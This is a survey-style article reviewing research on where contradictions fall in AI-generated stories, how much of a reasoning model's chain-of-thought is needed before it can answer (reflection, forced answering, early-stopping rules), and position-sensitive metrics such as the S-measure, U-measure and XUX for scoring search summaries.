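Li and colleagues say that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story, but their averages for seven types of error are mostly earlier. Contradictions about dates come at 49% on average, five other types between 34% and 41%, and confusions of narrative perspective at 12%. The judge treats the earlier of two conflicting statements as true, so a contradiction's position is always that of the later one. If both statements were placed at random, the later one would come two-thirds of the way through on average. These contradictions therefore come earlier than chance would predict, which is the opposite of the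 pattern in summaries.

The judge may be missing some of the late errors, though. It found 55% of 1,000 errors planted in other stories, far more than the 17% found by two professional novelists, but it missed enough that its results could be biased. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports an audit of an AI judge for the same kind of error. That judge reported the type of contradiction under test in 25% of the control passages, which contained none, and it typically counted a single planted contradiction under about four headings.

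Li and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty by the entropy of their word choices, which is high when many words are about equally likely. In two Qwen3 models, entropy was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. A developer could measure it during writing and check uncertain passages wherever they occur, instead of assuming that the end is worst. This would be a rough guide at best, because on SALT many models' confidence scores were barely better than chance at separating the correct parts of an answer from the incorrect ones.

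## How much of a reasoning trace is needed to reach the answer?

A model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning for an answer that is a single number. Researchers have tested whether it could have stopped sooner, mostly on mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Some look for the place in the trace where the model first writes an answer. Others cut the trace at a chosen point and make the model answer from the prefix. With both methods, they find a good deal of text after the point where the model could have answered. Most of that text doesn't change the answer, but some of it corrects mistakes, so simple rules for stopping early can lose a lot of accuracy.

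### Where the model first writes an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. The sets ranged from Math500, where the best models get over 95% right, to AIME, a much harder school competition. Each model produced 3,427 traces. A language model then read the traces and marked the lines that gave a possible answer. People checked a sample of 426 marked answers and agreed with about 94% of them. They saw only the marked lines, so this check couldn't reveal earlier answers that had been left unmarked.

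The researchers call the text between one possible answer and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These are the averages over the five test sets for five of the models:

| Model | Tokens up to the first answer | Tokens of reflection | First answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
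| Magistral Small | 9,465 | 6,477 | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7,918 | 3,305 | 81.2% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7,189 | 3,114 | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3,763 | 1,005 | 79.3% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5,061 | 894 | 61.5% | 64.4% |

Reflection looks like poor value here. Magistral Small spends 41% of these tokens on it and gains three percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is because it counts reflections rather than problems. A trace that solves an easy problem and then restates the answer six times adds six unchanged answers to the total. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong 18.8% of the time and its final answer 15.3%, so the text after the first answer removed nearly a fifth of its errors. On Math500 it removed two thirds of them, raising accuracy from 92.2% to 97.4%. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Grading may explain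 some of this difference, since AIME answers are always whole numbers and the other sets include expressions that a program could more easily misread.

Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as it wrote its first answer, using a small second model to detect it. This saved 30% of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then let the model continue to its third answer on problems where a classifier predicted that reflection might help. This raised accuracy to 81.8% and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

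Reflections may also be useful as training data. The researchers trained two other models on traces cut at the first, second and so on up to the sixth answer, with the same number of training tokens each time. The models trained on traces with six answers scored about four points higher than those trained on traces with one. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers, possibly because the longer traces showed the models several ways to solve each problem.

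### The first correct answer as a boundary

Zhen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Overthinking*, divide a trace at the first sentence that contains the correct answer. They call the text after this boundary external redundancy and measure it as a share of the whole:

external redundancy = tokens after the first correct answer / all tokens

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token trace for a problem whose answer is 46. It suggests 37 at token 250, then finds its mistake and writes 46 at token 600. The external redundancy is the 400 tokens after the first correct answer, or 40% of the trace. Kang and colleagues would start counting reflection at token 250, because their method counts from the first answer whether or not it is right.

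For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, external redundancy was 36% on GSM8K, 52% on MATH500 and 31% on AIME 2024. The MATH500 figure is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' results, in which reflection makes up only 25% of the tokens for the same model and test set. External redundancy starts after the first correct answer and reflection after the first answer of any kind, so external redundancy should be the smaller of the two. One reason for the mismatch may be that Kang and colleagues count only the text between answers, which would leave out any text after the last one. Their traces are also shorter, averaging 1,783 tokens against 2,836 in the other study. In addition, a program that searches for the correct number may find it in the working before the model offers it as an answer, which would raise the external redundancy figure. Zhen and colleagues trained their models only on problems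 with numerical answers of at least two digits, to make such accidental matches rarer.

The boundary is useful for analysing finished traces and for training, where Zhen and colleagues based a penalty on it. A model can't use it to decide when to stop on a new problem, because finding it requires the correct answer. A trace that never reaches that answer has no boundary, and open-ended tasks may have no single sentence that could serve as one.

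Text before the boundary can also be redundant. Zhen and colleagues measure this by how similar in meaning neighbouring stretches of the trace are, on the theory that a model making no progress keeps writing much the same thing. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher on this measure than human-written solutions did, in samples of 20 problems from each of three test sets. Some similarity is necessary, though, because each step of an argument has to connect with the last.

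### Cutting the trace and forcing an answer

A model might be able to give its answer earlier in the trace than where it states it. Forced answering tests this by keeping only a prefix of a finished trace, adding the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and having the model write its response. Repeating this with longer and longer prefixes gives a series of answers from the same trace.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut traces after every sentence. Their answer convergence ratio is the share of the trace that the model needs before its forced answer stops changing:

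convergence ratio = sentence from which the answer never changes / total number of sentences

Suppose a trace has ten sentences, and forcing an answer after each one gives 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 12, 18, 18, 18 and 18. The answer stays at 18 from the seventh sentence on, so the ratio is 0.7.

On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that need little reasoning, the fraction of its trace that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B needed to reach its answer was most often near 0. It was most often about 0.8 on the easier mathematics sets and 0.9 on the hardest problems. The model got only 35% of NaturalQuestions right, so many of the answers it settled on early must have been wrong.

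The ratio can also be computed only after the trace ends, because until then the answer might still change. Liu and Wang therefore tried stopping the model mid-trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for several sentences in a row.

| Test set | Most common convergence ratio | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy with the agreement rule | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | near 0 | 35.0% | 38.4% | 37% |
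| GSM8K | about 0.8 | 89.4% | 87.6% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | about 0.8 | 91.0% | 55.0% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | about 0.9 | 33.3% | 14.1% | 77% |
| AIME 2024 | about 0.9 | 73.3% | 13.3% | 82% |

The rule slightly improved results on factual questions but made them much worse on hard ones. In the ten-sentence example, a rule that needs three matching answers would stop at the third sentence and return 12. The rule must often have stopped too early on MATH-500 as well, because it removed 75% of the tokens even though answers typically settled about 80% of the way through. A classifier that Liu and Wang trained on the model's internal activations kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 90% but saved only 17% of the tokens.

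In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the MATH500 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved with its full trace. They kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a sentence in which the model says it has enough information to answer. With 75% of the trace, the model still got over 90% of these problems right. With 50%, it got about three quarters right, and with 25%, nearly half.

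When Han and colleagues cut the reasoning trace in half, the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers. Their conclusion that the essential information comes early and later steps contribute little therefore seems too strong. Some wrong answers also became right after a cut, and more did so as the cuts got deeper. Some of these corrections may be luck, because a model that answers a problem again will sometimes get it right. The researchers don't report how often wrong answers become right when the model answers again from the full trace, which would show how many of the corrections were luck.

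The result also depends on how much the model can reason after the cut. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each forced answer. With that limit, the same 7B model got 82% of MATH500 right with no trace and 93% with a full one. Han and colleagues' added sentence leads straight into the final answer, which probably explains why the model did worse with a quarter of its trace in their experiment than with no trace in this one. When the limit is generous, the model can do its reasoning in the response, which makes the trace look less necessary than it is.

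### Accuracy along the trace

Guan and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 92,448 traces from six models on 963 problems in mathematics, science and coding. They cut each trace roughly every 256 tokens and generated 16 answers from each prefix. The share of correct answers at each cut gives an accuracy curve for the trace. They found the earliest point where the curve reached its maximum, then measured how much text followed it and how far accuracy had fallen by the end of the trace.

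| Test set | Accuracy with no trace | Accuracy with the full trace | Tokens after the peak | Fall from the peak to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

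The method probably overstates both the share of a trace that comes after the model's most accurate point, which it puts at nearly two thirds, and the drop in accuracy from continuing, because it picks the best of many noisy measurements. If the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly from every prefix of a trace, more reasoning would neither help nor harm. But with 30 cuts and 16 answers at each, the highest score would be about 12 out of 16, or 75%, by luck alone. The method would then record a fall of about 25 points from that peak and, on average, place more than half of the trace after it.

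The study's appendix shows the same bias. With 4 answers per cut, 74.7% of tokens came after the peak and the fall was 11.1 points, compared with 69.1% and 9.9 points with 8 answers, and 64.3% and 9.0 points with 16. Both figures would presumably keep shrinking with more answers. Luck makes the most difference when the model is unsure of the answer, which may be why GPQA-Diamond shows the largest fall and MATH500 the smallest. Finding the peak with half of the answers and measuring its accuracy with the other half would remove this bias from the size of the fall.

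The general shape of the curves is more reliable than the position of their peaks. Early in a trace, another 256 tokens often raised accuracy. Later, most steps left it unchanged, and falls became more common relative to rises. When the same model attempted the same problem twice, the share of tokens after the peak differed by 20 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is noise, but its size suggests cutting every trace at the same percentage would not work well.

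### Why matching answers are a poor reason to stop

Liu and Wang's agreement rule failed on hard problems, but a stricter version might have worked. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested this idea in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*. They saved complete traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems, then forced an answer of at most 32 tokens after every 64 tokens of each trace. Using saved traces let them try any stopping rule without changing what the models had written.

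In one group of 684 traces, all but five produced three matching answers in a row. Half of these streaks came within the first tenth of the trace. The repeated answer was right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the model finished its reasoning. On one problem, the model answered 37 ten times in a row when forced to answer before it had finished reasoning. A rule that stopped after three matching answers would have returned 37 at token 256, but the full trace reached the correct answer, 46.

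Mo and colleagues tested whether the model had settled on these early answers by asking for the answer in two different wordings at the same point in the trace. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, but only 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had settled on a wrong answer should give it under either wording, so many early answers seem to depend on how the researcher asks. Overall, the two wordings were about equally likely to get the right answer.

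Two people read 134 cases in which the model's answers matched but were wrong. They judged that the model had settled on the wrong answer in 25% of cases and was still working towards an answer in 57%. They attributed the other 19% to the question's format. All the cases came from one model and a rule that stopped it after very few matching answers, when unsettled answers are most likely.

An answer the model writes unprompted is much better evidence than a forced one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Math500, Kang and colleagues found that the first written answer was right 85% of the time. Mo and colleagues found that the first run of three matching forced answers was right only 50.5% of the time, even after they excluded answers containing words such as "wait" or "but". The model's final accuracy was about 91% in both studies. This also explains how most written answers can stay unchanged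 to the end of a trace, even though the model abandoned a forced answer that had matched several times in about half of the traces in this test.

Requiring a longer run of matches made stopping safer, but it used up most of the saving:

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer that the trace later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
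| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matches required, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would have changed. Stopping early gave a wrong answer instead of a right one in 155 of these cases, and a right answer instead of a wrong one in 16. In the other 45, both answers were wrong. These counts leave out traces that hit the length limit before finishing. If those traces count as wrong, the number of cases where stopping early helped rises from 16 to 57, still far fewer than 155.

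Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the rule, with different numbers of matches, intervals and minimum lengths. They had set three standards in advance, and the strictest allowed a loss of at most one percentage point in accuracy for a saving of at least 10% of the tokens. No version met any of the standards, but an existing method, DEER, met all three. DEER waits for a natural break in the reasoning, has the model try an answer, and stops if the model gives that answer a high enough probability. At the setting that met the strictest standard, it lost 0.3 points and saved 28% of the tokens. A more cautious setting saved 21% with essentially no change in accuracy.

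Some of the later text in these traces is therefore safe to cut, at least on competition mathematics. The difficulty is finding where to cut, and DEER did better mainly because it used the model's confidence. The agreement rule still failed every standard when Mo and colleagues applied it only at natural breaks.

### Why accuracy falls among the longest traces

Accuracy often seems to fall as reasoning traces get longer, which is puzzling if later reasoning usually corrects answers. Researchers commonly show this fall by making models answer after, say, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and plotting accuracy among the traces still running at each point. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that the curve can fall even when every trace is getting better. Models tend to finish easy problems early, so the remaining traces are increasingly for hard problems.

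Suppose a model attempts 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones, and finishes all the easy ones between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens:

| | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy problems | 54 (90%) | already finished |
| 40 hard problems | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) |
| All traces still running | 64 of 100 (64%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Accuracy among running traces falls by 24 points, from 64% to 40%. Yet the model solved six more hard problems and, if its answers to the easy ones didn't change, lost nothing. Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects by adding and subtracting the earlier accuracy of the traces that keep running, which is 25% here:

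total change = (40% − 25%) + (25% − 64%) = 15 − 39 = −24 points

The improvement within the same traces is 15 points. The selection effect is −39 points and comes entirely from the easy problems dropping out.

The researchers applied this to six small reasoning models, adding up the changes from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. These are some of the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Change among running traces | Change within the same traces | Selection effect |
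|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

The traces still running improved in every configuration tested, including different precisions and a second set of problems. The evidence is weaker for very long traces. In a test from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the improvement was 7.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.4 to +21.8.

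A rising average could still hide some traces in which the model reaches the right answer and then loses it. To decide whether to stop, a developer needs to compare two probabilities at the same point:

gain in accuracy from stopping = P(correct if the model stops now) − P(correct if it continues)

Deciding whether to stop a reasoning trace early requires estimating both the chance that its current answer is right and the chance that its final answer will be. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, but their current answers are 75% and 25% likely to be correct. Stopping now would raise the first trace's chance of being right by 25 points and lower the second's by the same amount. Tracking the forecast of the final result over time doesn't reveal this difference, because an accurate forecast already accounts for any harm that more reasoning will do and so has no tendency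 to fall as that harm approaches.

Zhou and colleagues restarted the reasoning four times from each of 379 points where the 1.5B model had a correct forced answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, but at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the right answer. Most of the losses came from a few problems. This test is the most favorable case for stopping, because the researchers chose only points where the current answer was right and continuing could not improve it. A developer deciding when to stop wouldn't know which answers were right.

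The researchers then inserted a false correction at 90 of these points, telling the model that it had made an error and that the answer was a different number. When they forced an answer immediately, the model was right only 32% of the time. When they let it continue, it was right 94% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction. A forced answer can therefore be a poor predictor of what the model will conclude if it has time to check.

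On mathematics, at least, stopping a trace early mainly saves tokens, since even perfect stopping would have improved accuracy only slightly. Stopping each trace at its best point, chosen using the correct answers, raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B model, and used 39% fewer tokens. Guan and colleagues similarly estimated that the 7B model's accuracy on MATH500 fell 2.8 points from its peak. They reported much larger falls on science and coding tasks that Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

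### Does length help, or only what the text contains?

Later text might help because of what it contains, or because each extra token gives the model more computation before it has to answer. Wang and Reid (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They had 25 models solve each problem many times and paired short traces with traces at least 1.5 times as long. An AI judge read the traces with the numbers hidden and kept only pairs that followed the same plan.

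Before this matching, longer traces looked much less accurate. For Qwen3-4B, the link between length and accuracy was strongly negative because the model wrote more on attempts that were going badly. Among traces with the same plan, the difference nearly vanished. On MATH-500, the longer traces of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate than the shorter ones. For the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, the longer traces were 1.9 points more accurate, or 3.2 points with Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge.

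The researchers also had a language model label the extra text without knowing which answers were right. Verifying a step was more common when the longer trace won than when it lost, and in the DeepSeek family, so was substituting the answer back into the problem. Restating and elaborating on earlier steps were no more common when the longer trace won.

In a separate experiment, Wang and Reid gave six models short worked solutions padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding made little difference. The padded solutions did 2 to 25 percentage points worse than solutions of similar length that explained the steps more fully. This is good evidence against the idea that these models benefit from extra tokens whatever they contain. It doesn't rule out some benefit from extra computation, since text that explains a step may also lead to more useful computation.

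Matching traces by plan can't measure the value of switching approaches after one fails. Switching is an important use of length, but it changes the plan as well as making the trace longer.

Failed attempts left in a trace can also do harm. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 traces per problem from each of ten models. Shorter traces for the same problem were generally more accurate, but the best predictor of accuracy was the share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning. Removing the failed attempts from traces with wrong answers raised accuracy. The most harmful text can therefore be in the middle of a trace, where cutting off the end won't remove it.

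### Four points that are easy to confuse

In the 1,000-token trace described earlier, the model suggests 37 at token 250 and writes the correct answer, 46, at token 600. Suppose also that its forced answer becomes 46 at token 550 and stays 46, and that it finishes substituting 46 back into the problem at token 800.

| Point | Position in the example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first written | Token 250, or 600 for the first correct one | Read the trace; the first correct answer also requires the solution |
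| Answer stable | Token 550 | Force answers throughout the finished trace |
| Answer safe to stop at | Depends on the accuracy a developer will give up | Compare stopping with continuing over many traces |
| Answer checked | Token 800 | Find a test of the answer in the trace and see that it passes |

The answer in this trace is stable from token 550, but stopping there isn't necessarily safe. At a similar point in other traces, the answer may be wrong and the next few hundred tokens may correct it. If stopping at such points gave the right answer 94% of the time and continuing gave it 95% of the time, a developer might accept the loss to save 45% of the tokens. If stopping gave the right answer only 85% of the time, the developer would probably let the model finish checking. On simple factual questions, it may be safe to skip the trace.

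The check between tokens 600 and 800 leaves the answer at 46, so Kang and colleagues would count it as reflection that changed nothing, and Zhen and colleagues would count it as external redundancy. The same 200 tokens would have been valuable if the model had written 37 at token 600. Whether such checks are worth generating depends on how often they find an error, which a developer can't tell from a trace where the check passed.

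## How can a metric score the order and position of content?

A count of padding ignores order, so a metric that gives more credit to an early answer has to record where each piece of useful content appears. Web search researchers built such metrics more than a decade ago, when they wanted phones to show a short answer instead of a page of links. These metrics give a piece of information less credit the later it appears. The reduction depends on an estimate of how long people will read, and there is little evidence to guide that estimate.

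### The One Click Access task

NTCIR, a Japanese series of shared tests for search systems, ran the first One Click Access task in 2011. Each system received a query and had to return one short text, with the most important information first and as little else as possible. The task used 60 Japanese queries about celebrities, local places, definitions and general questions, with a target length of 500 characters for desktop computers and 140 for phones (Sakai and Kato, 2012, *One Click One Revisited*).

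The organisers listed the nuggets for each query before any system took part, and five assessors voted on how important each nugget was. Every nugget also had a vital string, roughly the shortest text that would convey it. For the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka's date of birth, the vital string was "1928.11.03". Assessors then read each system's text and marked which nuggets it contained and where.

### The S-measure

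The official score, the S-measure, multiplies each nugget's weight by the amount of reading time left when the nugget ends:

S = sum of w × max(0, L − offset) for the nuggets in the text / the same sum for an ideal text

Here w is the nugget's weight and the offset is the character at which it ends. L represents the reader's patience, so a nugget that ends after L characters scores zero. In the task, L was 500 characters, which an average Japanese reader can read in about a minute.

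Suppose a text has nuggets of weight 3, 2 and 1 that end at characters 50, 150 and 300. With L = 500, the top half of the formula comes to:

3 × 450 + 2 × 350 + 1 × 200 = 2,250

A second text puts 200 characters of preamble in front of the same content. Its nuggets end at characters 250, 350 and 500, and the sum falls to 1,050.

| L | Nuggets first | Preamble first | Value lost to the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
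| 250 | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| 500 | 2,250 | 1,050 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 5,250 | 4,050 | 23% |

The preamble removes all of the text's value for an impatient reader and less than a quarter of it for a patient one. The texts are the same in every row, so how much position matters depends on the choice of L.

The unnormalised score is the area under the cumulative curve from 0 to L, if the curve steps up by each nugget's weight where the nugget ends. Dividing 2,250 by 500 gives 4.5 out of 6, the average weight collected by a reader who is equally likely to stop at any of the first 500 characters. With the preamble, the average is 2.1. A linear discount therefore amounts to assuming that readers stop at random before L.

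The formula divides by the score of an ideal text, so a result of 1 is roughly ideal. The ideal text contains only the vital strings in order of importance, with the shorter one first when two are equally important. If each vital string in the example has 20 characters, the denominator is 2,800 at L = 500, so the first text gets 0.80 and the second 0.38.

### Padding after the last nugget

A system can add any amount of text after its last nugget without changing its S-measure. Asked for the three duties of a Japanese citizen, one system wrote 15 characters and another wrote 441, most of them irrelevant. Both named the duties at the start, so their scores were close, at 0.988 and 0.977.

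Sakai and Kato therefore added the T-measure, for terseness:

T = total length of the vital strings found / length of the text

The 15-character text scores only 0.40, although Sakai and Kato call it almost perfect, and the 441-character text scores 0.014. T is harsh because it counts the words that join facts into sentences as waste.

They combine the two scores in a weighted average called S-sharp:

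S-sharp = (1 + β²) × T × S / (β² × T + S)

A larger β gives more weight to S. Sakai and Kato recommend β = 10 because T alone was poor at finding statistically significant differences between systems. At that setting, the combined score drops noticeably only when a text is nearly all padding, as with the 441-character text, which falls to 0.57. In the worked example, adding 200 useless characters to the end of the first text lowers its score only from 0.78 to 0.76, while adding them to the start lowers it to 0.37. With β = 1, the score starts at 0.32 and falls to 0.21 or 0.18, so the position of the padding matters much less.

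### How the choice of L changes the ranking

Sakai and Kato rescored the ten entries in the 2011 task with different values of L. Ten entries make 45 pairs, and the rank correlations they report show roughly how many pairs changed order compared with the official ranking:

| Setting | Rank correlation with L = 500 | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1,000 (two minutes) | 0.96 | 1 |
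| L = 250 (30 seconds) | 0.78 | 5 |
| L = 50 (6 seconds) | 0.64 | 8 |
| No position discount | 0.87 | 3 |

Halving L changed the ranking more than ignoring position did. These figures count only nuggets that both assessors found, but the pattern is the same when nuggets found by either assessor are counted.

For example, when the query was the name of a resort, one team's system found four nuggets, which ended at characters 81, 232, 312 and 326. Another team's system found three, all within the first 48 characters. The second system scored 0.332 against the first's 0.200 at L = 500, and its lead grew at L = 250, to 0.528 against 0.120. The first team was better at covering important information, and the second was better at putting it early.

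Sakai and Kato suggest reporting both settings. L = 250 was also the best at finding statistically significant differences, better than scoring without a discount. That makes it sensitive but not necessarily accurate, since a metric can consistently separate systems by qualities that readers don't care about. The ten entries also came from only three teams.

The list of nuggets seems to matter less than L. In *Click the Search Button and Be Happy*, Pavlu, Ekstrand-Abueg and colleagues report on the second round of the task, which covered English and Japanese. When they removed a random half of the nuggets, the ranking still correlated with the original at about 0.90. Apart from texts written by people, the top Japanese entries were simple baselines that joined search snippets or copied the first sentences of a Wikipedia article. An encyclopedia article usually opens with its most important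 facts, so a position-sensitive score ought to favor those sentences. Pavlu and colleagues left it to future work to test whether the scores match users' own judgments.

### Scoring the text that people read

The S-measure takes it for granted that people start at the first character and read every one. Sakai and Dou (2013), in *Summaries, ranked retrieval and sessions*, introduced the U-measure, which can drop that assumption. It first builds a trailtext, which joins together everything the user read, in the order they read it. It then applies the same straight-line discount to positions in the trailtext:

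U = sum of gain × max(0, 1 − position / L)

The gain is the value of the information at that position. If eye tracking shows that a reader skipped the 200-character preamble, the trailtext leaves it out, and the two texts in the example get the same score. Sakai's encyclopedia entry *U-Measure* (2018) also lists clicks and mouse movements as possible evidence. Without such records, an evaluator has to build the trailtext from a model of how people read, so the score again depends on assumptions about reading.

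A trailtext can also run across several pages and searches, so L can be far larger. *How Intuitive Are Diversified Search Metrics?* (Sakai, 2013) sets L to 132,000 characters, based on more than 21 million Bing sessions. With that L, a 200-character preamble would reduce each nugget's weight by about 0.15%, so the score for a single response would barely reflect position.

*Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model of how people read answers written by a language model, in which they read statements in order, lose attention as they go, and stop once they have what they need. The score adds up the usefulness of each statement multiplied by the chance that the reader reaches it. It is highest when the most important statements come first, as in a news article.

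Gienapp, Scells and colleagues had no studies of how people read generated answers, so they took these features from research on other documents. They say that user experiments are needed to find the right discount. They also leave out skipping because, they argue, an irrelevant statement scores zero whether or not anyone reads it. But skipping also affects the statements that follow. A reader who skips a preamble reaches the answer sooner, yet the model still discounts the answer as if the reader had read the preamble.

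### Averaging over the lines where readers stop

Search engines now often put a generated summary above their results, with a short overview followed by sections with headings. Sakai, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Plans for Evaluating Structured Generative Search Summaries*, propose scoring these line by line. The overview, each heading and each statement count as one line. People or language models rate the lines for qualities such as relevance and support from the cited documents. The expected user experience score (XUX) then averages over the lines at which a reader might stop:

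X(l) = total score of lines 1 to l / l

XUX = average of X(l) over all the lines

All stopping points are equally likely, up to a maximum number of lines that plays the same part as L. Suppose a summary has four lines, and each is either good, scoring 1, or bad, scoring 0:

| Order of the lines | X(1) | X(2) | X(3) | X(4) | XUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, good, bad, bad | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
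| Bad, bad, good, good | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Someone who reads to the end gets the same content either way, so the whole difference comes from readers who stop earlier. X(l) widens the gap because it divides by the number of lines read. Without that division, the averages would be 1.75 and 0.75, a ratio of 2.3 instead of 3.8.

Unlike the S-measure, XUX falls when padding follows the useful content. Deleting the two bad lines from the first summary would raise its score from 0.79 to 1. But deleting one of the good lines as well would leave the score at 1, so XUX doesn't penalize missing information. Sakai and colleagues therefore pair it with a comprehensiveness score, which pools the sections of several summaries for the same query and measures how evenly each summary covers the pool.

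XUX counts each line once, however long it is, so a system could improve its score by packing good material into a long overview that takes a minute to read. The S-measure avoids this problem by counting characters.

The paper, published in May 2026, describes a plan, and Sakai and colleagues don't appear to have published results since. They intend to set the weights from human choices between pairs of summaries, then check how often the scores agree with held-out choices. They will also damage copies of summaries by removing all the headings or the first section. Both changes remove content, so neither isolates the effect of order. Moving the first section to the end would better test whether the score should depend on position.

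### Do people read the way the metrics assume?

In *Two-layered Summaries for Mobile Search*, Kato, Pavlu and colleagues (2016) compared a position-sensitive score with people's preferences. The first layer of each summary contained general information and links to more detailed sections. The score averaged U-measures over the paths that readers with different interests might take. Crowd workers compared pairs of summaries for 25 English and 25 Japanese queries, and were told to consider how much useful information they could get and how quickly.

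The score agreed with the workers' preferences more often when L was larger than the standard value. For English, agreement peaked at 74.2% with L at 24,000 characters, rather than the standard 1,500. For Japanese, it peaked at 70.6% with L at 2,000, rather than the standard 500. At these settings, moving a nugget back by 200 characters reduces its weight by less than 1% in English and 10% in Japanese. The English workers' choices therefore gave almost no support for discounting later nuggets, even though the instructions mentioned speed.

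Kato and colleagues point out that paid workers may be more patient than people searching for something. The workers had already chosen a query that interested them and spent at least three minutes reading about it, then took about 25 seconds on each comparison. Someone in a hurry might well prefer a steeper discount on later content.

A smooth discount may also be the wrong shape. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) studied 30 people using a specialist search engine that displayed the first four lines of each generated summary. On average, they expanded a summary about once and clicked on search results nearly four times. For most of these readers, the value of a sentence would have depended much more on whether it was above the cut-off than on its exact position. If the display in the worked example showed 200 characters, readers would see two of the first text's three nuggets and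 none of the second's. Swapping the two visible nuggets would change the S-measure but not which nuggets readers saw.

Chang and colleagues' webcam data fit the general assumption that early text gets more attention, but layout also affected where people looked. When two responses appeared side by side, people concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one. In the left-hand one, which they read faster, they looked more at the end of the first line and the start of the next few. People finished short responses quickly and reread them, so the order of the content probably made little difference to what they took in.

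Reading speed varies with the writing too. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) compared answers of about 250 words that people and GPT-4o wrote from the same retrieved documents. On a standard reading-ease scale, where higher is easier, the human answers centred on 50, about high-school level, and GPT-4o's on a little over 20, which is university level. Dense writing raises the S-measure by fitting more nuggets into the first 500 characters, but a reader may need more than a minute to read those characters.

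### Nuggets that depend on each other

Adding up nuggets gives each one the same value regardless of what surrounds it. In the chicken response, "74 °C" and "in the thickest part" could be separate nuggets, but the second means nothing without the first. One nugget can also contain another. A text that gives the year of someone's doctorate also shows that the person has one, so a simple sum could credit the text twice. Pavlu and colleagues planned to study the effect of removing such overlapping nuggets.

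The problem is worse when the order affects the meaning. Suppose an argument has three premises of weight 1, which end at characters 100, 200 and 300, and a conclusion of weight 3, which ends at 400. With L = 500, it scores 1,200. Moving the conclusion to the front raises the score to 1,800, so the original order loses a third of the possible credit.

That penalty is fair if the reader just wants the result, but not if the reader is learning a proof or would dismiss a surprising conclusion without the reasons for it. In repair instructions, "switch off the power" has to come before "remove the cover", even if the second has the greater weight. Sakai and Kato admit that their rule for building the ideal text is crude and may conflict with readability.

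An evaluator can instead compare the order of the content with a correct sequence. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a test of how well models remember long conversations, does this when it asks for events in order. It uses a version of Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

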